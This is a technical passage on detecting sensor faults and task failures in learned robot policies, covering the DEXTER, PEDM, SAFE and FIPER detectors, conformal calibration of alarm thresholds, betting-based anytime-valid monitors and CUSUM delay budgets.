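These scores can all miss an offset that has been present since start-up. A distance reading that is always 1.5 metres too long still lies in the normal range and shrinks at the expected rate as the robot approaches the wall.

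A second sensor can reveal the offset. For two sensors that measure the same quantity with independent errors, a simple score is

$$z_t = \frac{\big(y_t^{(1)} - y_t^{(2)}\big)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their normal errors. If a laser is accurate to 0.05 metres and a radar to 0.1 metres, an offset of 1.5 metres in one of them gives a score of about 180 in the first step.

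The comparison fails if one cause affects both sensors in the same way. It also does not identify the faulty sensor, unless the designers have already decided to trust one as a fallback measurement. Two working sensors can also disagree, as when a laser beam passes through a glass door but an ultrasonic sensor detects the door.

### Errors that persist over time

Early tests of detectors for reinforcement learning mostly used random noise that was independent at each step, or lasting changes such as stronger gravity. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued that many real faults cause errors that are correlated over time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, distorts a series of images in the same way.

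They tested this by changing the pattern of the noise but not its strength. Agents learned to control a pole on a cart, a two-link pendulum and a robot arm in simulation, with independent noise in their observations. Partway through a test episode, the noise $Y_t$ began to depend on its previous value,

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise and a $\phi$ close to one makes errors last for many steps. In a second version, the noise depended on its value two steps earlier.

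The tests measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. PEDM, the leading detector at the time, averaged only 0.59 when the noise affected the observations. A change in the noise pattern may barely affect any single transition, so a one-step prediction error can look normal. PEDM did well only on the robot arm with noise that depended on the previous step, averaging 0.84.

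Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, a detector that analyzes the last 10 observations together. For each dimension of the observation, it computes statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest of the data, then turns these statistics into a score. DEXTER beat PEDM in 17 of the 18 settings with observation noise. With strong noise on the pendulum, it reached an AUROC of 0.99, while PEDM was at chance level. On the robot arm, DEXTER reached only 0.60 to 0.63 when the noise depended on the value two steps earlier.

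The result reversed for severe faults of the older kind, such as large errors in the commands or a strong outside force. PEDM was better in 9 of 10 such settings, while DEXTER was better in 9 of the 10 milder versions. With severe noise in the cart's actions, PEDM reached 0.98 and DEXTER only 0.55. A large fault can show up in a single transition, but DEXTER detects it only after it has affected enough of the window. The researchers therefore suggested using both.

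### Nine kinds of anomaly on a simulated lander

Later work has developed both approaches. Prashant and colleagues combined learned transition models with statistical guarantees in 2025. Mittag and colleagues compared PEDM with seven other detectors, including one that, like DEXTER, uses statistics from a window of readings.

The comparison used LunarLander, a simulation in which a learned policy lands a spacecraft using a main engine and two side engines. Each observation has eight numbers for the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. They created the five anomalies that affect only the readings by altering recordings of normal runs. They introduced the other four, which affect the engines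 or the motion, during flight so that the policy would react to them.

Some scores rise towards the end of every run, even when nothing is wrong. A detector that uses such a score can appear to detect anomalies when it is only detecting that the run is nearly over. To prevent this, the researchers compared the scores from each anomalous run with scores from a normal run at the same time steps. With this correction, the average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart.

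The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that score above a threshold set to catch 95 percent of anomalous steps. The delay uses each detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
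| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
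| Larger movements at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Larger movements with the main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC (0.874), followed by the window statistics (0.839). The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649, although it detected the sudden shift immediately. A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM's threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data, so many anomalous scores stayed below it. When every movement became larger, the window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

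Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one was correct a moment earlier. If a robot drives towards an obstacle at 2 metres per second and its distance readings arrive 0.5 seconds late, they are 1 metre too long. Once the delay has begun, they still shrink by 0.2 metres per step, which is normal under the transition score. A mismatch appears when the robot changes speed. If it brakes, the readings keep shrinking at the old rate for another half second, but the robot may already have started braking too late. A reliable timestamp on each reading would expose the delay much more directly than an anomaly score.

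The figure for delayed readings comes from altered recordings, so the lander never flew using delayed readings. A policy that acted on late readings might move abnormally, which could make the fault easier to detect. The experiment also used only one policy and observations of eight numbers, so the ranking may not hold for robots with cameras. It did not include the time-correlated noise that PEDM failed to handle in 2024, so it gives no evidence that newer detectors handle such noise better.

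### Unusual readings and dangerous ones

All these scores measure whether a reading is unusual or inconsistent, but an engineer wants to know whether it is dangerous. Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, and a learned policy can fail in a situation that looks familiar.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that includes work first published in 2024, describes a simulation in which a policy controlled two mobile robots that had to close a box. When Agia and his collaborators changed the size and shape of the box beyond what the policy had seen in training, it still succeeded in 41 percent of runs. They also tested three detectors that compared observations with those from normal runs, and each raised an alarm in every successful run with the changed boxes.

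Some detectors judge whether the robot is failing at its task instead of whether the observation is new. Several of these use information from the policy itself. They are designed for policies that plan a short sequence of actions at a time and can produce different plans for the same observation. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, work this way.

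**Consistency between plans.** A policy usually makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, so two successive plans cover some of the same time steps. STAC, part of a monitor called Sentinel that Agia describes, samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution has changed over the shared steps. With a new plan every $k$ steps, the score after $j$ comparisons is

$$\eta_{jk} = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik}, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),$$

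where $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new distributions over the shared steps and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance between them. The score grows quickly if the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

In the runs with changed boxes, one version of STAC detected 99 percent of failures and raised no alarm in 93 percent of successful runs. It is less effective when a policy consistently does the wrong thing, and detected only 44 percent of failures in tests where most were of this kind. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check video of the robot for progress on the task. Together, STAC and the model detected 93 percent of these failures. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm. However, the vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond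 in the original work, which is far too slow to prevent a collision.

**Features inside the policy.** *SAFE* (2025) uses the internal features of a VLA, which are the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. These features tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even in different tasks. A small neural network $g$ learns to recognise that region from successful and failed runs. In one version, the score is

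$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $e_\tau$ are the features at step $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts the network's output into a number between 0 and 1.

On tasks seen in training, this version was only slightly better than a Mahalanobis score, with an average AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80 in simulation. On new tasks, it reached 0.78, while the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.67. In one simulated benchmark, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones. The Mahalanobis score also used failed runs in this comparison, measuring whether the features were closer to those of successful or failed runs.

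*SAFE* adds less than a millisecond of computation per step, whereas sampling 10 plans instead of one made two of the tested VLAs about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. *SAFE*'s main disadvantage is that it needs examples of failure. The tests on a real robot arm used 30 failed and 30 successful runs for each of 13 tasks. Collecting that many failed runs is feasible when failure means dropping a cup, but not when it means hitting a person.

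**Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions.** *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that needs data only from successful runs. It raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. One neural network, $g$, has random weights that never change, and a second, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce its output on observations $O_t$ from successful runs. The difference between them,

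$$s_{\mathrm{RND}}(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert_2,$$

should be larger for observations that $f_\theta$ has not learned. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples $B$ plans of $H$ actions each and adds up the estimated entropy $\hat E$, a measure of how widely the actions are scattered, at each planned step:

$$s_{\mathrm{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i|t}, \dots, a^{(B)}_{t+i|t}\big).$$

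Entropy is more suitable than variance here. If half of the sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large even though both routes are good. The entropy stays fairly low because the actions form two tight groups. FIPER sums each score over a short window, so one strange image does not trigger an alarm.

In five tasks, three simulated and two with real robots, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16 percent and detection to 72 percent. Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. With its best threshold, this rule caught 93 percent of failures but raised false alarms in more than half of successful runs. They still suggest it for robots whose failures could endanger people, because it reacts sooner. For every detector,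 they chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best on the test tasks, so the results may be worse on new tasks.

These detectors raise fewer alarms for harmless novelty, but they don't address sensor faults. Their tests changed objects, starting positions or tasks while the sensors kept working. Both of FIPER's scores depend on the current observation, so a camera that freezes on a familiar image may not raise either score unless the image clearly conflicts with the robot's joint readings. A robot that has to handle sensor faults therefore needs a transition score or a second sensor, even if it also has a detector for task failure. A failed task may also be harmless, such as a badly folded rope, and a robot can complete its task while breaking a safety limit.

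## Setting the alarm threshold

An anomaly score has no natural scale. A reconstruction error of 40 may be ordinary for one camera and a sign of failure for another, so engineers set the alarm threshold using scores from recorded runs. Recordings of normal runs show how often a threshold would cause false alarms, and recordings of faults show how often it would miss them.

### False alarms per step, per episode and per hour

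A detector that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per step gives 36 false alarms an hour. The table shows the same conversion for lower rates. Its last column assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent.

| False alarms per step | False alarms per hour | One-minute episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 45% |
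| 0.01% | 3.6 | 5.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 0.6% |

Real scores are correlated over time. A reflection that stays in the camera's view for two seconds can push the score over the threshold at 20 steps in a row. The average number of false alarms per hour is the same as it would be with independent scores, but the alarms come in bursts and affect fewer episodes. Engineers who need a false-alarm rate per episode therefore have to measure it on whole episodes. They can also state the mean time between false alarms, which they trade against detection delay (see "Fitting the detection delay into the time available").

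### Calibration on normal runs

To set a rate per step, engineers compute scores for normal data that they did not use to fit the detector. They then compare each new score $a$ with these $n$ calibration scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$p = \frac{|\{i : a_i \ge a\}|}{n}.$$

The conformal p-value $p$ of a new observation is the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own score. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a basic detector that raises an alarm when $p$ falls below a limit $\epsilon$. The rate of false alarms per step is then at most about $\epsilon$.

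The reasoning depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new data is equally likely. A new normal score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones.

Even with exchangeable data, raising alarms based on single steps causes too many false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images for a simulated car whose camera delivers 20 images a second. A new normal image has a 1 in 2,041 chance of scoring higher than all the calibration images. If the car raised an alarm only for such images, it would still have about 35 false alarms an hour.

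Consecutive images from one run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with images from other runs. Whole runs can be exchangeable if the robot records them under the same mix of conditions in which it later works. Engineers can then limit the false-alarm rate per run by taking the highest score from each of 99 normal runs and setting the threshold at the highest of these 99 values. At most 1 in 100 new normal runs should raise an alarm, however strongly the scores within a run are correlated.

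Setting the threshold from normal runs does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. The frozen distance sensor in the earlier example scores lower than an average normal reading, so no threshold set this way would catch it.

### Calibration on known faults

To limit misses, engineers need examples of what the detector should catch. Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed a method for warning systems, such as one that alerts a driver to a likely collision, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). The method compares each new situation with recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe, and limits the share of unsafe situations that get no warning.

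Their guarantee covers one decision at a time, whereas a robot's detector makes many correlated decisions in each run. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* adapts the method by taking only one score from each recorded run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record runs together with the robot's true state, which shows when the perception error first left its normal range.
2. From each run with such a fault, take the anomaly score at the first faulty step. These scores form the set $A$.
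3. During operation, count how many scores in $A$ are higher than the new score $a$, and compute
$$q = \frac{|\{a' \in A : a' > a\}| + 1}{|A| + 1}.$$
4. Raise an alarm if $q \le 1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the chosen risk tolerance. In other words, raise an alarm unless the new score ranks among the lowest fault scores.

The full algorithm also breaks ties at random. The first faulty step is the right one to use because the controller needs the alarm no later than that moment. The probability of missing this deadline when a fault occurs satisfies

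$$P(\text{miss}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the state, the estimate and the score at the first fault during calibration, and $P'$ is their distribution at the first fault during use. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under $P$ and $P'$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

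Suppose engineers have 49 fault scores and choose $\delta = 0.03$. Without any shift, the bound on the probability of missing a fault is $0.03 + 1/50 = 5$ percent. The robot raises an alarm when $q \le 0.97$, which means that at most 47 of the 49 fault scores are higher than the new one. The threshold is therefore the second-lowest fault score. A new fault is equally likely to take any of the 50 ranks, and the detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest two, so the actual probability of a miss is $2/50 = 4$ percent, slightly below the 5 percent bound.

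The bound holds for any anomaly score, even a useless one, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. If the score were random noise, the threshold in this example would still catch 96 percent of faults, but it would also raise an alarm at 96 percent of normal steps.

Normal and anomalous scores often overlap. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos tested a detector on airport images, with people as the unfamiliar class, and reports an AUROC of about 0.85. At that level, a threshold low enough to catch nearly every anomaly will usually flag many normal images too. Calibrating on both safe and unsafe runs can reduce false alarms. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), combining 25 unsafe runs of a simulated quadcopter with safe runs produced fewer false alarms than calibrating on either kind alone,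 while keeping the limit on misses.

#### How many faults are enough

With 19 or fewer recorded faults, the procedure can keep the miss rate within 5 percent only by raising an alarm at every step. Luo and colleagues prove a related lower bound on false alarms. Any method that uses only the ranking of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1 - (1+T)\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of recorded faults and $\epsilon$ is the permitted miss rate. With 9 faults and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, at least half of all safe situations will trigger an alarm. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 faults are enough for good results at 5 percent.

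A detector that misses 5 percent of faults has a 21 percent chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect result on 30 faults proves little. An ordinary statistical test needs 59 faults without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fixed detector misses no more than 5 percent.

The conformal method needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 49 independent fault scores and the second-lowest as the threshold, about 29 percent of calibration sets would produce a detector that misses more than 5 percent of faults, and about 4 percent would produce one that misses more than 10 percent.

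Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter more to a company with a large fleet, because warnings can fail together. In two driving datasets, they found no strong correlation between failures. However, if all the robots in a fleet use the same threshold, an unlucky calibration set affects them all.

### The taxiing aircraft

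Sinha and colleagues tested the procedure in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at a constant speed and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the line. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but in the tests the aircraft could also encounter rain, snow or darkness of random severity, starting at a random time.

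A perception fault was an error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, also trained on clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk tolerance tested. At a tolerance of 5 percent, the false-alarm rate per run was close to zero. In a series of runs at a tolerance of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80 percent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

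The remaining stops were unnecessary, although most were probably not false alarms. The experiment counts an alarm as false only if no perception fault ever occurs in the run, and an aircraft can sometimes stay on the runway even when its estimate is 2 metres off.

Together with the safety proof for the controller, the limit on misses gives an end-to-end guarantee. Provided that the planner has a valid plan at the start, the probability that the robot satisfies all its constraints throughout a run is at least

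$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|A|+1} - \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

To make the last term zero, Sinha and colleagues collected the calibration runs with the same controller and mix of weather as in the tests. A supervisor with access to the true state started the fallback at the first fault, so the aircraft was safe during data collection too. Outside a simulator, such a supervisor requires a second, more accurate way of measuring position.

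### Tests that stay valid throughout a run

The procedure above limits misses but not false alarms. A newer family of tests limits the probability of any false alarm in a run, even if the run has no fixed end. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains these tests as bets against a model of normal behaviour.

In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it at every step. A successful move multiplies the money by 1.1, and a failed one multiplies it by 0.4. The most favourable probability that the model allows is 0.85, which gives an average factor of

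$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995.$$

The gambler cannot expect to gain money if the model is right. If a wind raises the probability of success to 0.95, the average factor is 1.065, and the money tends to grow.

In general, the monitor computes a betting factor $E_t \ge 0$ at each step, whose average under the model is at most 1 given everything observed so far. It multiplies the factors to get the total evidence against the model:

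$$M_t = E_1 \cdot E_2 \cdots E_t, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

Under the model, the expected value of $M_{t+1}$ is never higher than the current value $M_t$. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test supermartingale, and it belongs to a broader class of evidence measures that statisticians call e-processes. Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb:

$$P\Big(\sup_{t \ge 0} M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha.$$

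A monitor that raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has at most an $\alpha$ probability of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. For $\alpha = 5$ percent, the threshold is 20, and the gambler's chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20.

This protection against false alarms delays the alarm. In the windy example, the evidence grows by about 4.5 percent per step and takes about 67 steps to reach 20. Even if every move succeeds, it takes 32 steps.

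The choice of bet determines how quickly the monitor responds. Kurečka and colleagues studied a broad class of models and proved that for every monitor with a valid limit on false alarms, there is a betting monitor that responds at least as quickly on every run. Their monitor combines many bets and detected errors faster than earlier monitors in tests on 925 problems in 23 simulated environments.

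The same idea works with different kinds of evidence. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the evidence is whether a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms over all the times the monitor samples the system, and lets the monitor choose those times.

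### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ of the robot's state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. Its expected value must not increase while the robot is in the safe set. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts at $x_0$ stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - B(x_0)$.

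When engineers learn $B$ from data, the condition on its expected value may fail in practice. The monitor tests it using the betting factor

$$E_{t+1} = 1 + \lambda_t \big(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le \frac{1}{B(x_t)}.$$

If $B$ rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and $\lambda_t$ is 10, the factor is 1.1. The monitor sets $\lambda_t$ from earlier changes in $B$, raising it after sustained increases and setting it to zero after decreases. On a simple system with a provably valid certificate, Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha$ set to 5 percent. For the starting state with the most alarms, 0.9 percent of runs raised one.

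The arm performed three simulated tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and placing a bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, which rotated the arm's motion commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs, which lasted up to 15 seconds each. The monitor's alarm triggered a protective stop, which set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

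In this test, $\alpha$ was 10 percent, which gives a standard threshold of 10. Cao and colleagues also tried thresholds that change during the run. A threshold that starts low produces earlier alarms but weakens the limit on false alarms.

| Threshold during the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs in which the arm left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
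| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The setting that reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19 therefore has a guarantee of 27 percent rather than 10. None of the three settings raised an alarm in 30 runs without faults, but a detector that raises false alarms in 9 percent of such runs would have about a 6 percent chance of the same result. In several tasks, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm at any of these thresholds.

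The experiment is also a limited test of observation detectors, because the faults affected the arm's movements and the monitor read 134 exact values, such as joint positions and object locations, directly from the simulator. If the readings used to compute $B$ froze, $B$ would stop changing, every betting factor would equal 1, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

An alarm also means only that the certificate is wrong, not that the system is unsafe. In another simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs, although the system never left the safe set. These alarms were statistically correct, but a robot would not have needed to stop for them.

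The limit on false alarms applies to one run, because the monitor resets its evidence at the start of each. A robot with a limit of 5 percent that completes 240 runs of 15 seconds each could average up to 12 false alarms an hour. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the hour below 5 percent, the threshold has to rise from 20 to 4,800, which delays detection.

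### Earlier detectors from Vanderbilt University

Cai and Koutsoukos had already combined conformal p-values with betting in 2020. If the p-values of normal images are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then

$$M_N = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon - 1}$$

is a fair bet for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three values of 0.01 in a row raise the evidence to 125. The detector averages $M_N$ over all values of $\epsilon$, so engineers do not have to choose one.

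The p-values of consecutive camera images are not independent. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, which lowered the p-values until the car had passed the sign. Cai and Koutsoukos note that over a whole run of correlated images, the evidence of an anomaly would keep growing even when nothing was wrong. One of their detectors therefore uses only the latest 5 to 20 images. The other generates several reconstructions of each image and computes a p-value for each reconstruction, although anything unusual in the original image affects all of them.

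With these changes, Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over a run. Cai and Koutsoukos instead searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images. They tested the detectors on a simulated car that had to brake behind a stopped vehicle, sometimes in heavier rain than in its training data. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 normal episodes, and they raised an alarm in all 92 episodes with heavier rain. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1 second.

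These results are good, but they have no mathematical bound. The test also recorded only whether an alarm came and did not check whether the car still had room to stop. The monitor of Cao and colleagues has a bound for the whole run because its bets do not require consecutive readings to be independent. It does require the expected change in $B$ to meet a condition, which designers have to show holds in normal operation.

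### When deployment differs from calibration

Calibration on faults works only for the kinds of fault engineers have recorded. The taxiing aircraft's detector was calibrated on bad weather. If the camera froze on a clear image, the reconstruction error would stay low and the aircraft would continue without an alarm. If frozen images made up 20 percent of the faults in service and the rest resembled the calibration data, the shift term could be as large as 0.2, raising the limit on misses from 5 to 25 percent.

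The theorem would still be correct, but engineers could not have calculated the 25 percent in advance because they did not know about the frozen images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the shift term tightly without further assumptions. A different controller can also cause a shift, for example if it drives faster and so reaches different states before a fault.

Luo and colleagues point out that recalibration requires fairly little data, since most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. This helps when a robot moves to a new site or a known season begins, but not with the first occurrence of an unexpected fault, which is the main reason for having an observation detector.

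Calibration on normal runs has the opposite problem, because the false-alarm rate in service can be far above the rate set during calibration if conditions change (see "Weighing false alarms against missed anomalies"). For example, a delivery robot calibrated in summer may raise alarms throughout the first snowfall, even if its policy handles snow well.

Betting tests need no recorded faults, but they need a correct description of normal behaviour. Kurečka and colleagues explain that engineers learn little from an alarm against a single learned model, because they already know that a model learned from limited data is never exactly right. Their method therefore tests a range of models and raises an alarm only when the observations fit none of them.

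A wider range prevents more unnecessary alarms but hides more faults. In the example of the robot on a line, designers could decide that light wind is harmless and extend the permitted probability of success from 0.85 to 0.95. A wind that raises the probability to 0.95 would then count as normal for moves to the right, and no fair bet on those moves would be expected to make money. The monitor could still detect the wind from moves to the left, which succeed only 55 percent of the time, but it would gather no evidence while the robot kept moving right.

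## Fitting the detection delay into the time available

A high threshold makes false alarms rare but delays correct alarms, and the robot keeps moving until the alarm. The robot from the earlier examples drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, reads its distance sensor 10 times a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. In this example, its operators accept one false alarm per 100 hours. To stop before the wall, the robot needs enough free space for the distance it travels between the start of an anomaly and the end of braking.

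### The time budget

If $d$ is the free distance ahead of the robot when the anomaly begins, the robot stops in time when

$$v\,\big(t_{\text{sample}} + t_{\text{evidence}} + t_{\text{score}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{actuator}}\big) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \;\le\; d .$$

The terms in the brackets are the times for:

- the first reading after the anomaly begins to arrive, at most 0.1 seconds here;
- the further readings that the detector needs before it raises an alarm;
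- the computation of the score from the last reading;
- the handover to the fallback controller;
- the response of the brakes.

The last term is the manoeuvre, which takes 1 metre. Suppose computing the score takes 0.05 seconds, switching another 0.05 and the brakes 0.1. These delays add 0.4 metres, and the wait for the first reading adds at most 0.2 metres. The robot therefore needs 1.6 metres even if one reading is enough for an alarm.

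An anomaly can begin at any moment, so the budget also limits speed during normal driving. The robot may travel at 2 metres per second only where the free distance is at least as long as the left-hand side. A learned policy might also speed up when it receives false readings, so the budget has to use the highest speed the policy could reach before the alarm, unless a separate limiter that relies on the wheel sensors prevents the robot from speeding up.

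### Why the detector accumulates evidence

One false alarm per 100 hours is one per 3.6 million readings. To find what this requires, we rescale the anomaly score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. We assume that successive scores are independent and normally distributed, and that an anomaly raises their mean by $\mu$.

A detector that reacts to single readings then needs a threshold of about 5. If an anomaly raises the mean score by 2, only about one reading in 760 exceeds that threshold. The alarm comes after 76 seconds on average, by which time the robot would have travelled 150 metres. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces this type of detector to Shewhart's work on industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and notes that it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier readings.

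E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. In the form that Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, apply to sensor faults, the detector computes

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score $z_k$ adds to the sum and the constant $b$, the bias, takes something away at every step. With $b = 1$, scores of 2.5, 0.8 and 3.1 bring the sum to 1.5, 1.3 and 3.4.

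The sum cannot fall below zero because a long period of normal driving would otherwise delay detection of a later anomaly. With $b = 0.5$, a sum without this limit would fall to about −300 within a minute. An anomaly that raised the mean score by 1 would then take another minute to bring the sum back to zero.

### Choosing the bias and the threshold

The bias has to lie between the mean score in normal operation and the mean score during an anomaly. If the bias is too low, the sum grows even when nothing is wrong and eventually exceeds any threshold. For the Kalman filter score described earlier, Murguia and Ruths show that the normal mean equals the number of sensor signals, so a detector that monitors three signals needs a bias above 3. If the bias is too high, the sum keeps returning to zero during a real anomaly.

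When engineers know the distributions of normal and anomalous scores, $f_0$ and $f_1$, the best quantity to add at each step is $\log\big(f_1(z_k)/f_0(z_k)\big)$. For a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations, this is equivalent to setting $b = \mu/2$. Halme and Koivunen give a simple rule for the threshold. If the detector adds log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ readings between false alarms. In the units of the rescaled score, the threshold is $\tau = \ln\gamma/\mu$. With $\gamma$ at 3.6 million, $\ln\gamma$ is 15.1, which gives these settings:

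| Shift the detector is tuned for | Bias $b$ | Threshold $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| Two standard deviations | 1 | 7.5 |

The size of a future anomaly is usually unknown, so tuning for a small one is safer. A detector tuned for a shift of one needs about 10 steps to detect a shift of two, compared with 8 for a detector tuned for two. But a detector tuned for a shift of two needs about 75 steps to detect a shift of one, compared with 30 for a detector tuned for one. The delay is this long because the bias equals the anomalous mean, so the sum has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations.

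### The shortest possible delay

Quickest change detection is the statistical study of how soon a change can be detected at a given rate of false alarms. Gary Lorden developed its first minimax theory, which judges a detector by its worst-case average delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the smallest possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides later showed that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible delay by this measure if its threshold gives exactly the required time between false alarms. Both results apply to independent readings whose distributions are known.

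The smallest average delay, in readings, is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \int f_1(z) \ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}\,dz .$$

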